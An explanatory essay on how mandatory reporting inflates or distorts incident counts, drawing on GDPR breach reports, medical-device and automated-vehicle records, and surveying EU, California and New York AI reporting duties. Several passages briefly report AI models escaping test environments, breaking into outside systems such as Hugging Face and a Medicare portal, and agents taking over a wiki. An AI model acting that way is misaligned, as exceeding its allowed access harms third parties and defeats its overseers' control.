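# How mandatory reporting changes AI incident counts

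## Why a count of reports is not a count of incidents

Incident reporting means telling a regulator or a shared database when something has gone wrong, so that others can learn from it. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done it for decades, partly by choice and partly because the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, now require certain AI developers to report certain serious events to the authorities. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027.

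When mandatory reporting begins, the number of reports usually rises, often several times over. The technology may have become more dangerous, but the same figures are also consistent with a technology that became slightly safer while the companies running it began to record incidents. Regulators with long experience of reporting tend to suspect the second explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices, and its *Device Adverse Event Overview* names better reporting as the likely cause of increases in the total, but gives no breakdown to support that judgement. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, goes further and treats a large number of reports, though not of serious accidents, as a possible sign of a good safety culture.

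### From event to report

An *incident* is a harmful or dangerous event that meets a stated definition, whether or not anyone reports it. A *report* is a record of a suspected incident that someone sends to a regulator or database. One incident can produce no reports, one, or several. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors build mainly from news stories, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

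A mandatory reporting law requires reports only of incidents that meet its definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so it adds nothing to the count that California law requires. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the case to argue for wider rules. Fischer and Presta know of no AI breakout so far that clearly meets California's definition or the nearly identical ones in New York and Illinois.

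*Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could occur, such as flights, miles driven or queries to a model. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The *true rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, including unreported ones. People usually want to know this rate when they ask how dangerous something is. For most AI systems, outsiders can't calculate it even roughly, because the companies don't publish how many people use a system or how many conversations they have with it. Medical devices have the same problem after some three decades of reports. The FDA warns that its reports alone cannot establish how common an event is, since some events go unreported and nobody knows how often people use the devices.

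An incident enters the count only if someone notices it (*detection*) and someone then reports it. The *capture probability* is the chance that both happen.

A reporting law can require a company to disclose the incidents it knows about, but the company has to detect them first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of the company's cybersecurity test records that began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

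The search also missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, but a count by disclosure date shows none in the first half of 2026, three on 30 July and one in September. The July cluster reflects when Anthropic looked. Other firms had the same experience that summer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

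The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) concludes that every current or proposed legal duty to report begins when a company knows of an incident. A company that never searches its logs therefore has little to report, and may not be breaking any reporting rule.

Even a company that knows about an incident may not report it promptly. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta add that Google did so only when a newspaper asked.

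### The basic equation

These quantities multiply:

**expected reports = exposure × true rate × probability of detection × probability of reporting**

The probability of reporting applies only to incidents that someone has already detected. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the process, and the count in any single year will be somewhat above or below it. The equation also assumes one report per incident, so if several people report the same event, the total rises unless someone removes the duplicates.

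Statisticians who study under-reporting use a shorter form of the same equation. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which the number of events varies at random around an average of λ, and each event has a probability *p* of being recorded. The recorded count then varies at random around an average of λ × *p*. Here λ is exposure times the true rate, and *p* is the capture probability.

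Suppose 100 incidents happen in the year before a reporting duty begins. Companies detect half of them and report 20% of those they detect. In the year after, 90 incidents happen, and companies detect 75% of them and report 80% of those.

| | Year before the duty | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 90 |
| Probability of detection | 50% | 75% |
| Probability of reporting, once detected | 20% | 80% |
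| Capture probability | 10% | 60% |
| Reports | 10 | 54 |

Reports rise 5.4-fold while incidents fall by 10%, because the probability that an incident is reported rises sixfold (6 × 0.9 = 5.4). A newspaper that printed only the report counts would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly conclude that incidents had increased.

The example does not account for exposure, which could change the result again. If use of the technology doubled between the two years, 90 incidents would mean that the true rate per unit of use fell by 55%.

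Even in the second year, 36 of the 90 incidents never reach the regulator. This is realistic, because mandatory reporting is seldom complete. Brazilian law requires health services to report every case of tuberculosis, but *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) cites World Health Organization estimates that the system captured 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. So the capture probability can change by several points from one year to the next, even in an established system and for a disease that doctors know how to diagnose. An AI model doing something it shouldn't in the middle of a long automated task is probably harder to detect than a case of tuberculosis.

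### Breaks in the world and breaks in measurement

A *structural break* is a lasting change, at some date, in the level or slope of a series or in the process that generates it. Statistical work often looks for changes in the average level, but Boldea and Hall (2025) review changes in slope, where the relation between variables shifts. A reporting duty might cause a single lasting rise in the count, or it might make the count climb faster as more companies learn to comply.

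The equation gives a way to sort breaks by cause. A break in the world is a lasting change in exposure or in the true rate: people use the technology much more, or each use becomes more or less dangerous. A break in measurement is a lasting change in detection, in reporting, or in the definition that decides what belongs in the count. In the example both happen at once and in opposite directions, with a small improvement in the world underneath a sixfold change in measurement. (A break in the world need not mean more danger per use, either. Twice as many cars on the road at the same accident rate will have twice as many accidents.)

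Two records of the same technology can shift abruptly at different times, which is one sign that counts depend on how incidents are recorded. California requires companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the automated-vehicle entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the mandatory reports reached 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

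A break-detection algorithm found five breaks in the compulsory record and three in the database, and only two of the dates matched. The compulsory record broke in early 2020, probably because of pandemic changes to testing, and in mid-2023, probably because of the suspension of operations at Cruise, one of the main operators. The database had neither break, but it had one in October 2022 that the compulsory record lacks. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also covers Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California. Even so, someone with only the news-based database would have missed two apparent changes in the world and found a break that the collision reports don't support.

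The AI Incident Database describes its contents as "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, because no law required anyone to report the rest. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors, also warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms.

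Deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people, are a harder case. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from the same database and adjusted for public attention, using Google search interest, and for exposure, using the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted series shifts upward in March 2022 and stays higher for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. They interpret this as a lasting change in the risk itself, and the shift still appeared when they varied the settings of the analysis. A real change in risk is therefore plausible, but search interest and GitHub popularity are rough measures of attention and exposure, and there is no compulsory record of deepfakes to check the result against. The series could look much the same if journalists had become more eager to write about deepfake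 fraud, or contributors more eager to submit it.

### When there are only a few incidents

Confusing a change in measurement with a change in the world does the most damage where incidents are rare, and recorded incidents are still rare for many AI risks. In the automated-vehicle series from the AI Incident Database, 57% of months have no incidents. Counts this small vary a lot by chance alone. A process that averages 10 reports a year can easily produce 5 in one year and 16 in another, even if neither the world nor the measurement changes.

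Years with no reports are especially easy to misread. If reports arrive independently and average three a year, about one year in twenty will have none. That average means 30 incidents a year if the capture probability is 10%, but only five if it is 60%. A year without reports is therefore much weaker evidence of safety before reporting becomes mandatory than after. Mengesha and colleagues list treating sparse or missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts.

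A few unusual entries can also account for almost all of an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Of the twelve entries for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Because a few entries can raise the estimate by four or five orders of magnitude, it does not yet measure a trend in harm.

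Insurers have to price these risks anyway. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with the growth of AI use and lists ways the index could mislead. Public attention increases reporting as use grows, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage. Company disclosures depend on investment in detection and on criteria that can change. An insurer that treated the report count in the worked example as an incident count would charge 5.4 times as much, even though the risk had fallen.

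A jump in reports does not by itself show whether the number of incidents changed, the capture probability (the chance that an incident is recorded) changed, or both did. A move from 10 reports to 54 fits a fall from 100 incidents to 90 if the capture probability went from 10% to 60%. It also fits a rise to 180 incidents if the capture probability rose only to 30%, and a rise to 540 if it did not change. Stoner and colleagues make the general point that every combination of incidents and capture probability with the same product explains the recorded count equally well. More data of the same kind does not help, because it also reflects only the product. Separating the two takes outside information, such as a group of incidents known to be complete or an independent estimate of how many go unreported. The answer is sensitive to that estimate. If the capture probability rose fourfold, the same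 5.4-fold jump in reports means 35% more incidents, but if it rose eightfold, the jump means about a third fewer.

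## What changes in the count when reporting becomes compulsory

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 in Britain, then still a member. From that day organisations had to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. A breach might be a hacked database, a stolen laptop or a letter posted to the wrong patient. The ICO received 367 reports in April, 657 in May and 1,792 in June, according to IT Security Guru's *ICO reveals fivefold increase personal data breach reports* (2018).

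Breaches almost certainly did not become five times as common in two months. But "people reported more" is not much of an explanation either, because a reporting duty can raise a count through several different causes, and some of them last while others fade within months. Two of them do not even fit the basic equation, which assumed one report per incident and no reports of anything else. Without those assumptions it becomes:

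**expected reports = incidents × capture probability × reports per incident + reports of events that were not incidents**

Each cause tends to produce a particular shape in the series. A *step* is a sudden, lasting move to a new level. A *spike* is a rise that soon reverses. A *ramp* is a rise to a new level over months. A *change of slope* is a lasting change in how fast the series rises or falls.

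| Cause | What changes | Usual shape, counting by date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report | People report a larger share of the incidents they have detected | Step, or a ramp while reporters learn the rules |
| Definition | The rule covers more or fewer kinds of event, or of organisation | Step up or down on the day of the change |
| Detection | People notice a larger share of the incidents that happen | Ramp, or a change of slope if detection keeps improving |
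| Several reporters | One incident produces more reports than before | Step, with spikes when a shared supplier fails |
| Backlog | Incidents from before the duty reach the regulator after it begins | Short spike |
| Over-reporting | People report events below the threshold, to be legally safe | Spike that fades as they learn the threshold |
| Change of channel | Reports that used to go to a voluntary scheme go to the compulsory one | Step up in one series and down in the other |
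| Late reports | The delay between event and report grows or shrinks | Short dip if it grows, short spike if it shrinks |
| Real change in safety | The duty leads organisations to prevent incidents | Gradual fall |

### Willingness and definitions

Some of the clearest evidence on willingness to report comes from a case with no legal duty. *Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation* (Clegg, West and Anderson, 2018) followed 24 clinics of a US medical group for five years. Staff in six of them received an hour's teaching on safety events, a one-page anonymous form, and monthly feedback comparing their clinic's reporting with that of the others. The remaining 18 clinics, matched by specialty and size, had none of this.

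In the six clinics, staff reported an average of 1.3 events per 10,000 patient encounters in the 15 months before the campaign and 12.0 during its 15 months. The rate peaked in the first month. When the feedback stopped, reporting fell abruptly, and 16 months later it was back at its old level. The comparison clinics showed no significant change at any point.

These are rates per encounter, so busier clinics can't explain the jump, and care in the six clinics is unlikely to have suddenly become nine times as dangerous. The teaching covered every type of safety event, so staff probably recognised more events and also reported a larger share of them. The effect may differ in size elsewhere, because the researchers picked clinics that they thought likely to take part. They also did not investigate why reporting fell. Still, the clinics show that greater willingness to report can raise counts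 temporarily rather than permanently. The campaign ended after 15 months, and although a law stays in force, the training and publicity around its launch often lapse too.

The GDPR changed the definition too, mainly by requiring more organisations to report. Previously, only some had to, including telecoms companies and financial firms, as Pinsent Masons' *ICO shares insight on data breach reporting requirements* explains. For the others, the regulator, the ICO, only considered reporting best practice. Shortly before the change, Simmons & Simmons doubted in *Can the ICO handle the truth?* that many had followed it.

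The health sector already had a reporting duty, according to the ICO's *Data security trends*, which allows a rough comparison. The figures for later quarters come from Civil Society's *Sixfold surge in charities reporting data breaches to ICO* (2018), Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Breach Reports Continue to Rise in Q2* and Civil Society's *Charities report 118 data breaches to the ICO in the final quarter* (2019).

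| Reports to the ICO | Jan–Mar 2018 | Apr–Jun 2018 | Jul–Sep 2018 | Jan–Mar 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | about 350 | 677 | 619 | 509 |
| All other sectors | about 610 | 2,469 | 3,437 | 2,754 |

By the summer of 2018, reports from outside the health sector had risen more than fivefold, while health reports had not quite doubled. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the increase came from organisations newly required to report. Health reports were already growing by more than 20% a quarter before the GDPR, so some of their later rise might have happened anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the GDPR may also have changed what health bodies had to report.

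Definitions can also change without a new law. In late 2019, ICO staff largely stopped filing cases under "general business" and chose more specific sectors instead. The ICO's *Incidents reported to us and what you can do to stay secure* (2024) warns that this will look like a fall in reports from general business. Regulators have similarly changed other counts by reclassifying certain aircraft landings and changing the crash threshold for automated vehicles.

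The same legal definition can also produce very different counts because people apply it differently. The law firm Pinsent Masons found that in the period after the GDPR began, Britain's ICO received an average of 1,276 notifications a month, while the French regulator received 307, the Italian 170 and the Spanish 94. Britain is unlikely to have had more than thirteen times as many breaches as Spain. Stuart Davey, a partner at the firm, complained of a lack of detailed guidance on when a breach meets the reporting threshold.

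### Better detection and old incidents

A reporting duty covers only the incidents a firm knows about, but it may also improve detection, because a firm that must report within 72 hours needs staff who can recognise a breach and pass the news on. Firms need time to build such systems, so better detection usually appears as a gradual rise in the count.

An outside prompt can speed up detection. In March 2023 hackers attacked Capita, a large British outsourcing company that runs services for councils and pension funds. Soon afterwards it emerged that Capita had also left files unsecured online. That May, the ICO (2023) encouraged organisations that used Capita's services to check whether the incidents had affected data they held and to consider reporting a breach if necessary. The Pensions Regulator wrote to more than 300 pension funds with a similar request. Any organisation that found a problem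 only because of these messages added to the count through detection, although the attack had happened weeks earlier.

When organisations search their old records, they may find incidents from long before, as Anthropic did in its test logs. If many search at once because a reporting duty is about to begin, the regulator receives months or years of old incidents in a few weeks. Reports spike, then fall once the organisations have worked through the old incidents.

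### Extra reports without extra incidents

Capita also shows how several parties can report the same event. By the time the BBC published *Capita hack*, around 90 organisations had reported breaches of data held by the contractor, all resulting from two incidents there. The number could have been far higher, since the attack affected 325 pension schemes, according to Stephenson Harwood's *ICO imposes a £14 million fine for data breach* (2025).

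The ninety reports about the March attack are enough to noticeably raise a national total. The ICO received 12,412 breach reports in 2024/25, or a little over 1,000 a month, according to its *Performance overview*. Separate reports make legal sense because each client was responsible for the data of its own members or customers. But a count of how often companies suffer a cyberattack should include the March attack only once.

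Over-reporting adds reports that involve no qualifying incident. An organisation that failed to report a breach under the GDPR risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, but it lost little by filing a needless report. In September 2018, the ICO's deputy commissioner told a business audience that the ICO's breach line was taking about 500 calls a week (Dipple-Johnstone, 2018, *CBI Cyber Security*). In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach fell below the threshold. Some organisations reported simply to be transparent, and others thought they had to report everything. According to Pinsent Masons, some even notified the ICO before they knew whether a breach had happened.

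How much of the jump could over-reporting explain? Suppose that a third of June's 1,792 reports were needless and that every one of April's 367 was justified. About 1,195 valid reports would remain in June, still more than three times the April figure. The actual share of needless reports in the count may well have been smaller, because the phone line filtered some of them out. Two-thirds of 500 calls a week comes to about 4,300 in a quarter, which is close to the 4,056 reports that the ICO recorded from July to September. (This check is rough, since it assumes that nearly all reports came by phone.)

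Dipple-Johnstone expected over-reporting to be a problem of the early months, and the ICO planned to discourage it. If the ICO succeeded, the count would have fallen after the summer of 2018 even if data security had not improved.

A change in where companies report is harder to spot, because it adds nothing to the total number of reports across all channels. British companies could also report cyberattacks voluntarily to the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body that, according to Dipple-Johnstone, does not share company information with the ICO for regulatory use. A company that had previously told only the centre, and after May 2018 told only the ICO, would raise the ICO's count by one without disclosing anything new to the state. If it told both, adding the two totals would count the attack twice. Moving reports between systems can also lower a count. ICO staff transfer some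 cases to a separate review system, and the regulator's public dashboard leaves those cases out. They may include some of the larger and more serious breaches.

### Event date and report date

A regulator can plot each report by the day the incident happened (the *event date*) or by the day the report arrived (the *report date*). The ICO publishes its figures by report date, according to its *Glossary of terms*. It also measures how long organisations take to report a breach after discovering it, so a breach that stayed hidden for a year can still count as a prompt report.

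A break in the count can move by months depending on whether incidents are counted by the date they happened or the date they were reported. For example, suppose an industry has a constant 20 incidents a month, of which companies report two. A reporting duty begins on 1 July, and companies then report 12 a month. They also search their records for January to June, find half of each month's 18 unreported incidents, and send all 54 to the regulator in July. The count first jumps in July if it uses report dates, but in January if it uses incident dates.

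| | Each month up to December | Each month, January–June | July | Each month from August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reports, by report date | 2 | 2 | 66 | 12 |
| Reports, by event date | 2 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

The count jumps to 66 in July and then settles at 12 when incidents are grouped by report date. When they are grouped by event date, it rises from two to 11 in January, half a year before the duty began, and barely changes in July. The January rise occurs only because the companies searched back that far. An analyst who looked for a break in the event-date count at the legal start date would conclude that the duty had made almost no difference.

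Shortening the reporting delay can also create a temporary spike. Suppose companies report 10 incidents a month, always two months late, and a new deadline makes them report each new incident immediately. In each of the first two months, the regulator receives 20 reports, 10 about earlier incidents and 10 about new ones. The count then returns to 10. Companies report no incidents that they would otherwise have left unreported, and if incidents are counted by the date they occurred, the total stays at 10 a month throughout.

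When incidents are counted by event date, the latest months always look too low because some reports have not yet arrived. If a third of reports take more than a month to arrive, the count for June will be at least a third below its eventual level at the end of June. Someone who compares the first months of mandatory reporting with complete figures from the year before may see an improvement that disappears once the late reports arrive.

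Deadlines do not eliminate reporting delays. Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO* found that 37% of the 32,541 breaches notified since 2019 missed the 72-hour limit. The true share may be slightly lower. When an organisation gives only the date it discovered a breach, ICO staff enter the time as midnight, so some punctual reports look late.

### One shape, several causes

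The GDPR figures rose from 367 in April 2018 to 657 in May and 1,792 in June. These monthly totals don't show whether reports climbed gradually or jumped on 25 May, when the new law took effect. If reports had arrived at April's daily rate through 24 May and at June's daily rate for the remaining seven days, May would have had about 710. The actual figure was 657, so a sudden jump fits nearly as well as a gradual climb.

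Reports started to rise before the law took effect, from 815 in the last quarter of 2017 to 957 in the first quarter of 2018. The ICO thought awareness of the GDPR and a new telephone helpline might be the reason. If some organisations start to comply early, comparing the months just before and just after the start date will understate the effect of the duty.

Reports fell after the summer of 2018. The quarterly totals average about 1,350 reports a month from July to September and 1,090 a month from January to March 2019. By early 2020 the monthly average was below 900, according to figures in Bitdefender's *As UK data breach reports drop, Britain's privacy watchdog reveals surge*, but this was still well over twice the level of early 2018. A decline in over-reporting would produce this pattern, but so would a cleared backlog, waning effort like that seen in the clinics, or a real improvement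 in security. The ICO also changed how it recorded incidents during this period. Because of the change, it published no figures for the last quarter of 2018, and its current dashboard starts only in April 2019. The new recording method could therefore account for part of the fall from 1,350 to 1,090.

Even when an outside shock appears to explain a drop in the count, it can be unclear whether fewer incidents occurred or fewer were reported. The ICO attributes a substantial drop in reports in the second quarter of 2020 to the first coronavirus lockdown. With offices closed, staff may have misdirected fewer letters and lost fewer files, which would be a fall in exposure. They may also have been slower to notice breaches or too busy to report them.

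Large changes in the count continue after the phase-in period, the months when reporters are still learning to comply. Breach reports to the ICO rose by 40% in 2025/26, to 17,431, seven years after the GDPR began.

In a much smaller example, from a hospital in eastern China, reports rose months after the official start of a new system. *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University introduced a new system for monitoring harm from medical devices on 1 May 2011. Staff filed five reports in 2010, on paper forms, and one in 2011 before an electronic reporting platform opened at the end of the year. In 2012 they filed 30, 25 of them through the platform.

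Chance could easily explain the fall from five to one, but not the rise to 30. A study that dated the change to May 2011 would have found that the new system at first did nothing or made reporting worse. The timing suggests that the rise came from an easier way to report. The FDA's much larger collection of device reports also has breaks that do not match the legal dates.

Reports can dip when people expect a change. At the same hospital, the number fell in 2013 and again in 2018, and Sun and colleagues blame plans to merge the platform into other hospital systems, which disrupted training and publicity. Reports could also fall before a reporting duty begins, if staff put them off until the new form is ready. Such a dip makes the jump that follows look larger than it is, and is easy to mistake for a real improvement in safety as organisations prepare for the law.

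### When a duty also prevents incidents

Regulators usually want a reporting duty to make people safer as well as better informed. A single measure can serve both aims and push the count both up and down. For example, in May 2018 the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance on what good security under the GDPR should achieve. It covered protection against cyberattacks, which should reduce the number of breaches, and detection of security events, which should increase the number of reports.

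The two effects cancel out when incidents fall by the same factor as capture rises. The *capture ratio* is the capture probability after the change divided by the capture probability before it. If the capture ratio is 2 and the number of incidents halves, the number of reports stays the same. A flat count after reporting becomes compulsory can therefore reflect a large fall in incidents, but only if capture improved.

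Timing makes the count harder to interpret, because reporting can change within days while prevention may take years. When that happens, the count rises first and falls later. The table below shows two very different histories that produce the same series of reports.

| Year | Reports | If the duty prevents incidents | If reporting fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duty | 200 | 1,000 incidents, 20% captured | 1,000 incidents, 20% captured |
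| 1 | 380 | 950 incidents, 40% captured | 1,000 incidents, 38% captured |
| 2 | 400 | 800 incidents, 50% captured | 1,000 incidents, 40% captured |
| 3 | 300 | 600 incidents, 50% captured | 1,000 incidents, 30% captured |
| 4 | 200 | 400 incidents, 50% captured | 1,000 incidents, 20% captured |

By the fourth year, the reporting duty has either prevented 60% of incidents or had no lasting effect. The second explanation is plausible because reporting in the clinics rose and then returned to its old level in much the same way.

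The Chinese hospital's later figures follow this pattern. Sun and colleagues' growth rates imply about nine reports in 2013 and nearly 190 in 2017, followed by a fall to 74 in 2020. They interpret the rise as a sign of better monitoring and the fall as a sign of more mature management of such events. Either interpretation could be right, but if more reports and fewer reports both count as success, the number of reports can't show whether the system works.

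The hospital could plausibly have prevented incidents by avoiding the suppliers with the worst products. Of the 66 events from 2020 that Sun and colleagues analysed, 59 had poor product quality as their probable cause, and the hospital now ranks manufacturers by risk to guide its purchasing. But the disruption to training and publicity in 2018 could have reduced reporting over the same years. Sun and colleagues suggest using questionnaires to find out how aware nurses, doctors and engineers are of the need to report. If the hospital had run them every year, steady awareness after 2017 would have made prevention the more likely explanation, while a sharp drop would have suggested that staff had stopped reporting incidents they saw.

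## The AI reporting duties and the records that precede them

Britain's data-protection regulator received 367 breach reports in April 2018, which it could compare with the count for the first full month under the GDPR. Most authorities that will collect AI incident reports have no earlier count to compare with, because until recently nobody had to report anything to them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that as of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). California passed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December.

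The table lists two duties from the EU's AI Act and one from each of the two states. In the Act, a *provider* is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses one.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
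| To whom | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same list; a voluntary code also names serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Nearly the same as California |
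| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | In practice December 2027 and August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Public output | No count required | No count required | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office |

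### High-risk systems in the EU

Of the AI reporting duties, Article 73 most resembles the older regimes for medical devices and aircraft. It covers the legal category of *high-risk* systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes these as either stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, or systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

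The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the consolidated text, under which an incident or malfunction qualifies if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms in the table. The word "indirectly" matters a good deal for the count because it could bring in harms that the software did not itself inflict. If a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the back of the queue and the patient dies, the death could qualify.

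The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, and Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that draft guidance from the European Commission gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider. Providers may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, so a count of documents will include some incidents twice.

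On a literal reading of the law, Article 73 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, the date many pages give, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the article. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, but its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, names only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so the postponement does not cover it.

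Article 73 does not yet bind anyone, though, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The rules that make a system high-risk are in the first section of Chapter III, and they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reached the market before Chapter III applies falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, except that the Act's outright bans still apply. So even if a recruitment tool already counted as high-risk in 2026, the Act would not yet cover it. Article 73 therefore takes practical effect on the postponed dates, and a series of reports that starts in August 2026 will begin with zeros because no provider yet has a legal duty to report.

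The exemption for older systems will also affect the count for years after the reporting duties start. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen every year with stand-alone systems, and providers report half of those that the law covers. If companies replace or redesign their systems at a steady pace over five years, the law covers on average 10% of systems in the first year, 30% in the second and 90% in the fifth. Reports then rise from 5 to 15 to 45 only because the law covers more systems, while the danger and the reporting rate stay the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whatever their age, which could add a sudden increase partway through the rise.

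The Article 73 count will also omit some serious incidents with high-risk AI. For AI in medical devices, providers report under Article 73 only breaches of fundamental-rights law, since the device rules already require reports of death and injury. The same limit applies to stand-alone systems whose providers have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a separate regime, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. If a faulty diagnostic system kills a patient or an AI-controlled press crushes a worker, the incident may therefore be counted in another series. This is sensible, since companies shouldn't have to report one death twice, but it means that a low number of deaths under Article 73 will be a poor guide to how many people AI has killed.

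Reports will also go to different authorities. Normally, the provider reports to the authorities of every member state where the incident occurred, so a single fault that does harm in five countries can add one report to each of five national totals. If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it uses, the report mostly goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Adding up the national figures would therefore count some incidents several times and miss others. National authorities must pass every serious incident on to the Commission, which makes it the only body likely to hold the complete set, but Article 73 does not require it to publish a total.

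The guidance meant to settle borderline cases is late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and held a consultation on it until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, which fit the schedule before the postponement. No final version seems to have appeared, so the September draft remains the best indication of how the Commission reads the law.

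The draft guidance interprets "serious incident" broadly and includes indirect harm. If the final text is narrower, the first official counts will be lower than the draft suggests. The Act also requires the Commission to reassess the guidance regularly, and each revision could change the reporting threshold without any change to the Act itself. Anyone who later finds a sudden change in the number of incidents reported under Article 73 will need the dates of the guidance as well as those of the law.

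### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's other duty, in Article 55, already applies. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the provision as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a separate template for these reports. Its draft guidance for high-risk systems does not cover them (European Commission, 2025).

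A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A signatory sends its first report within two days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, so one long incident can easily produce half a dozen documents.

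Cybersecurity breaches, which fall in the five-day category, do not appear by name in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, infrastructure, rights and property. A company that follows the Code may therefore report a breach that a company following only the Act would leave out.

OpenAI may already have filed a serious incident report that the law did not require. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had filed one about a German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds the event hard to fit into the statutory definition because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agent chatter filling a dormant wiki is hard to describe as serious harm to property. The Commission disclosed neither the date of the report nor the provision under which it was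 filed. The activity on the wiki dated from the spring, so the report may have come months after the event, but nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can calculate the delay.

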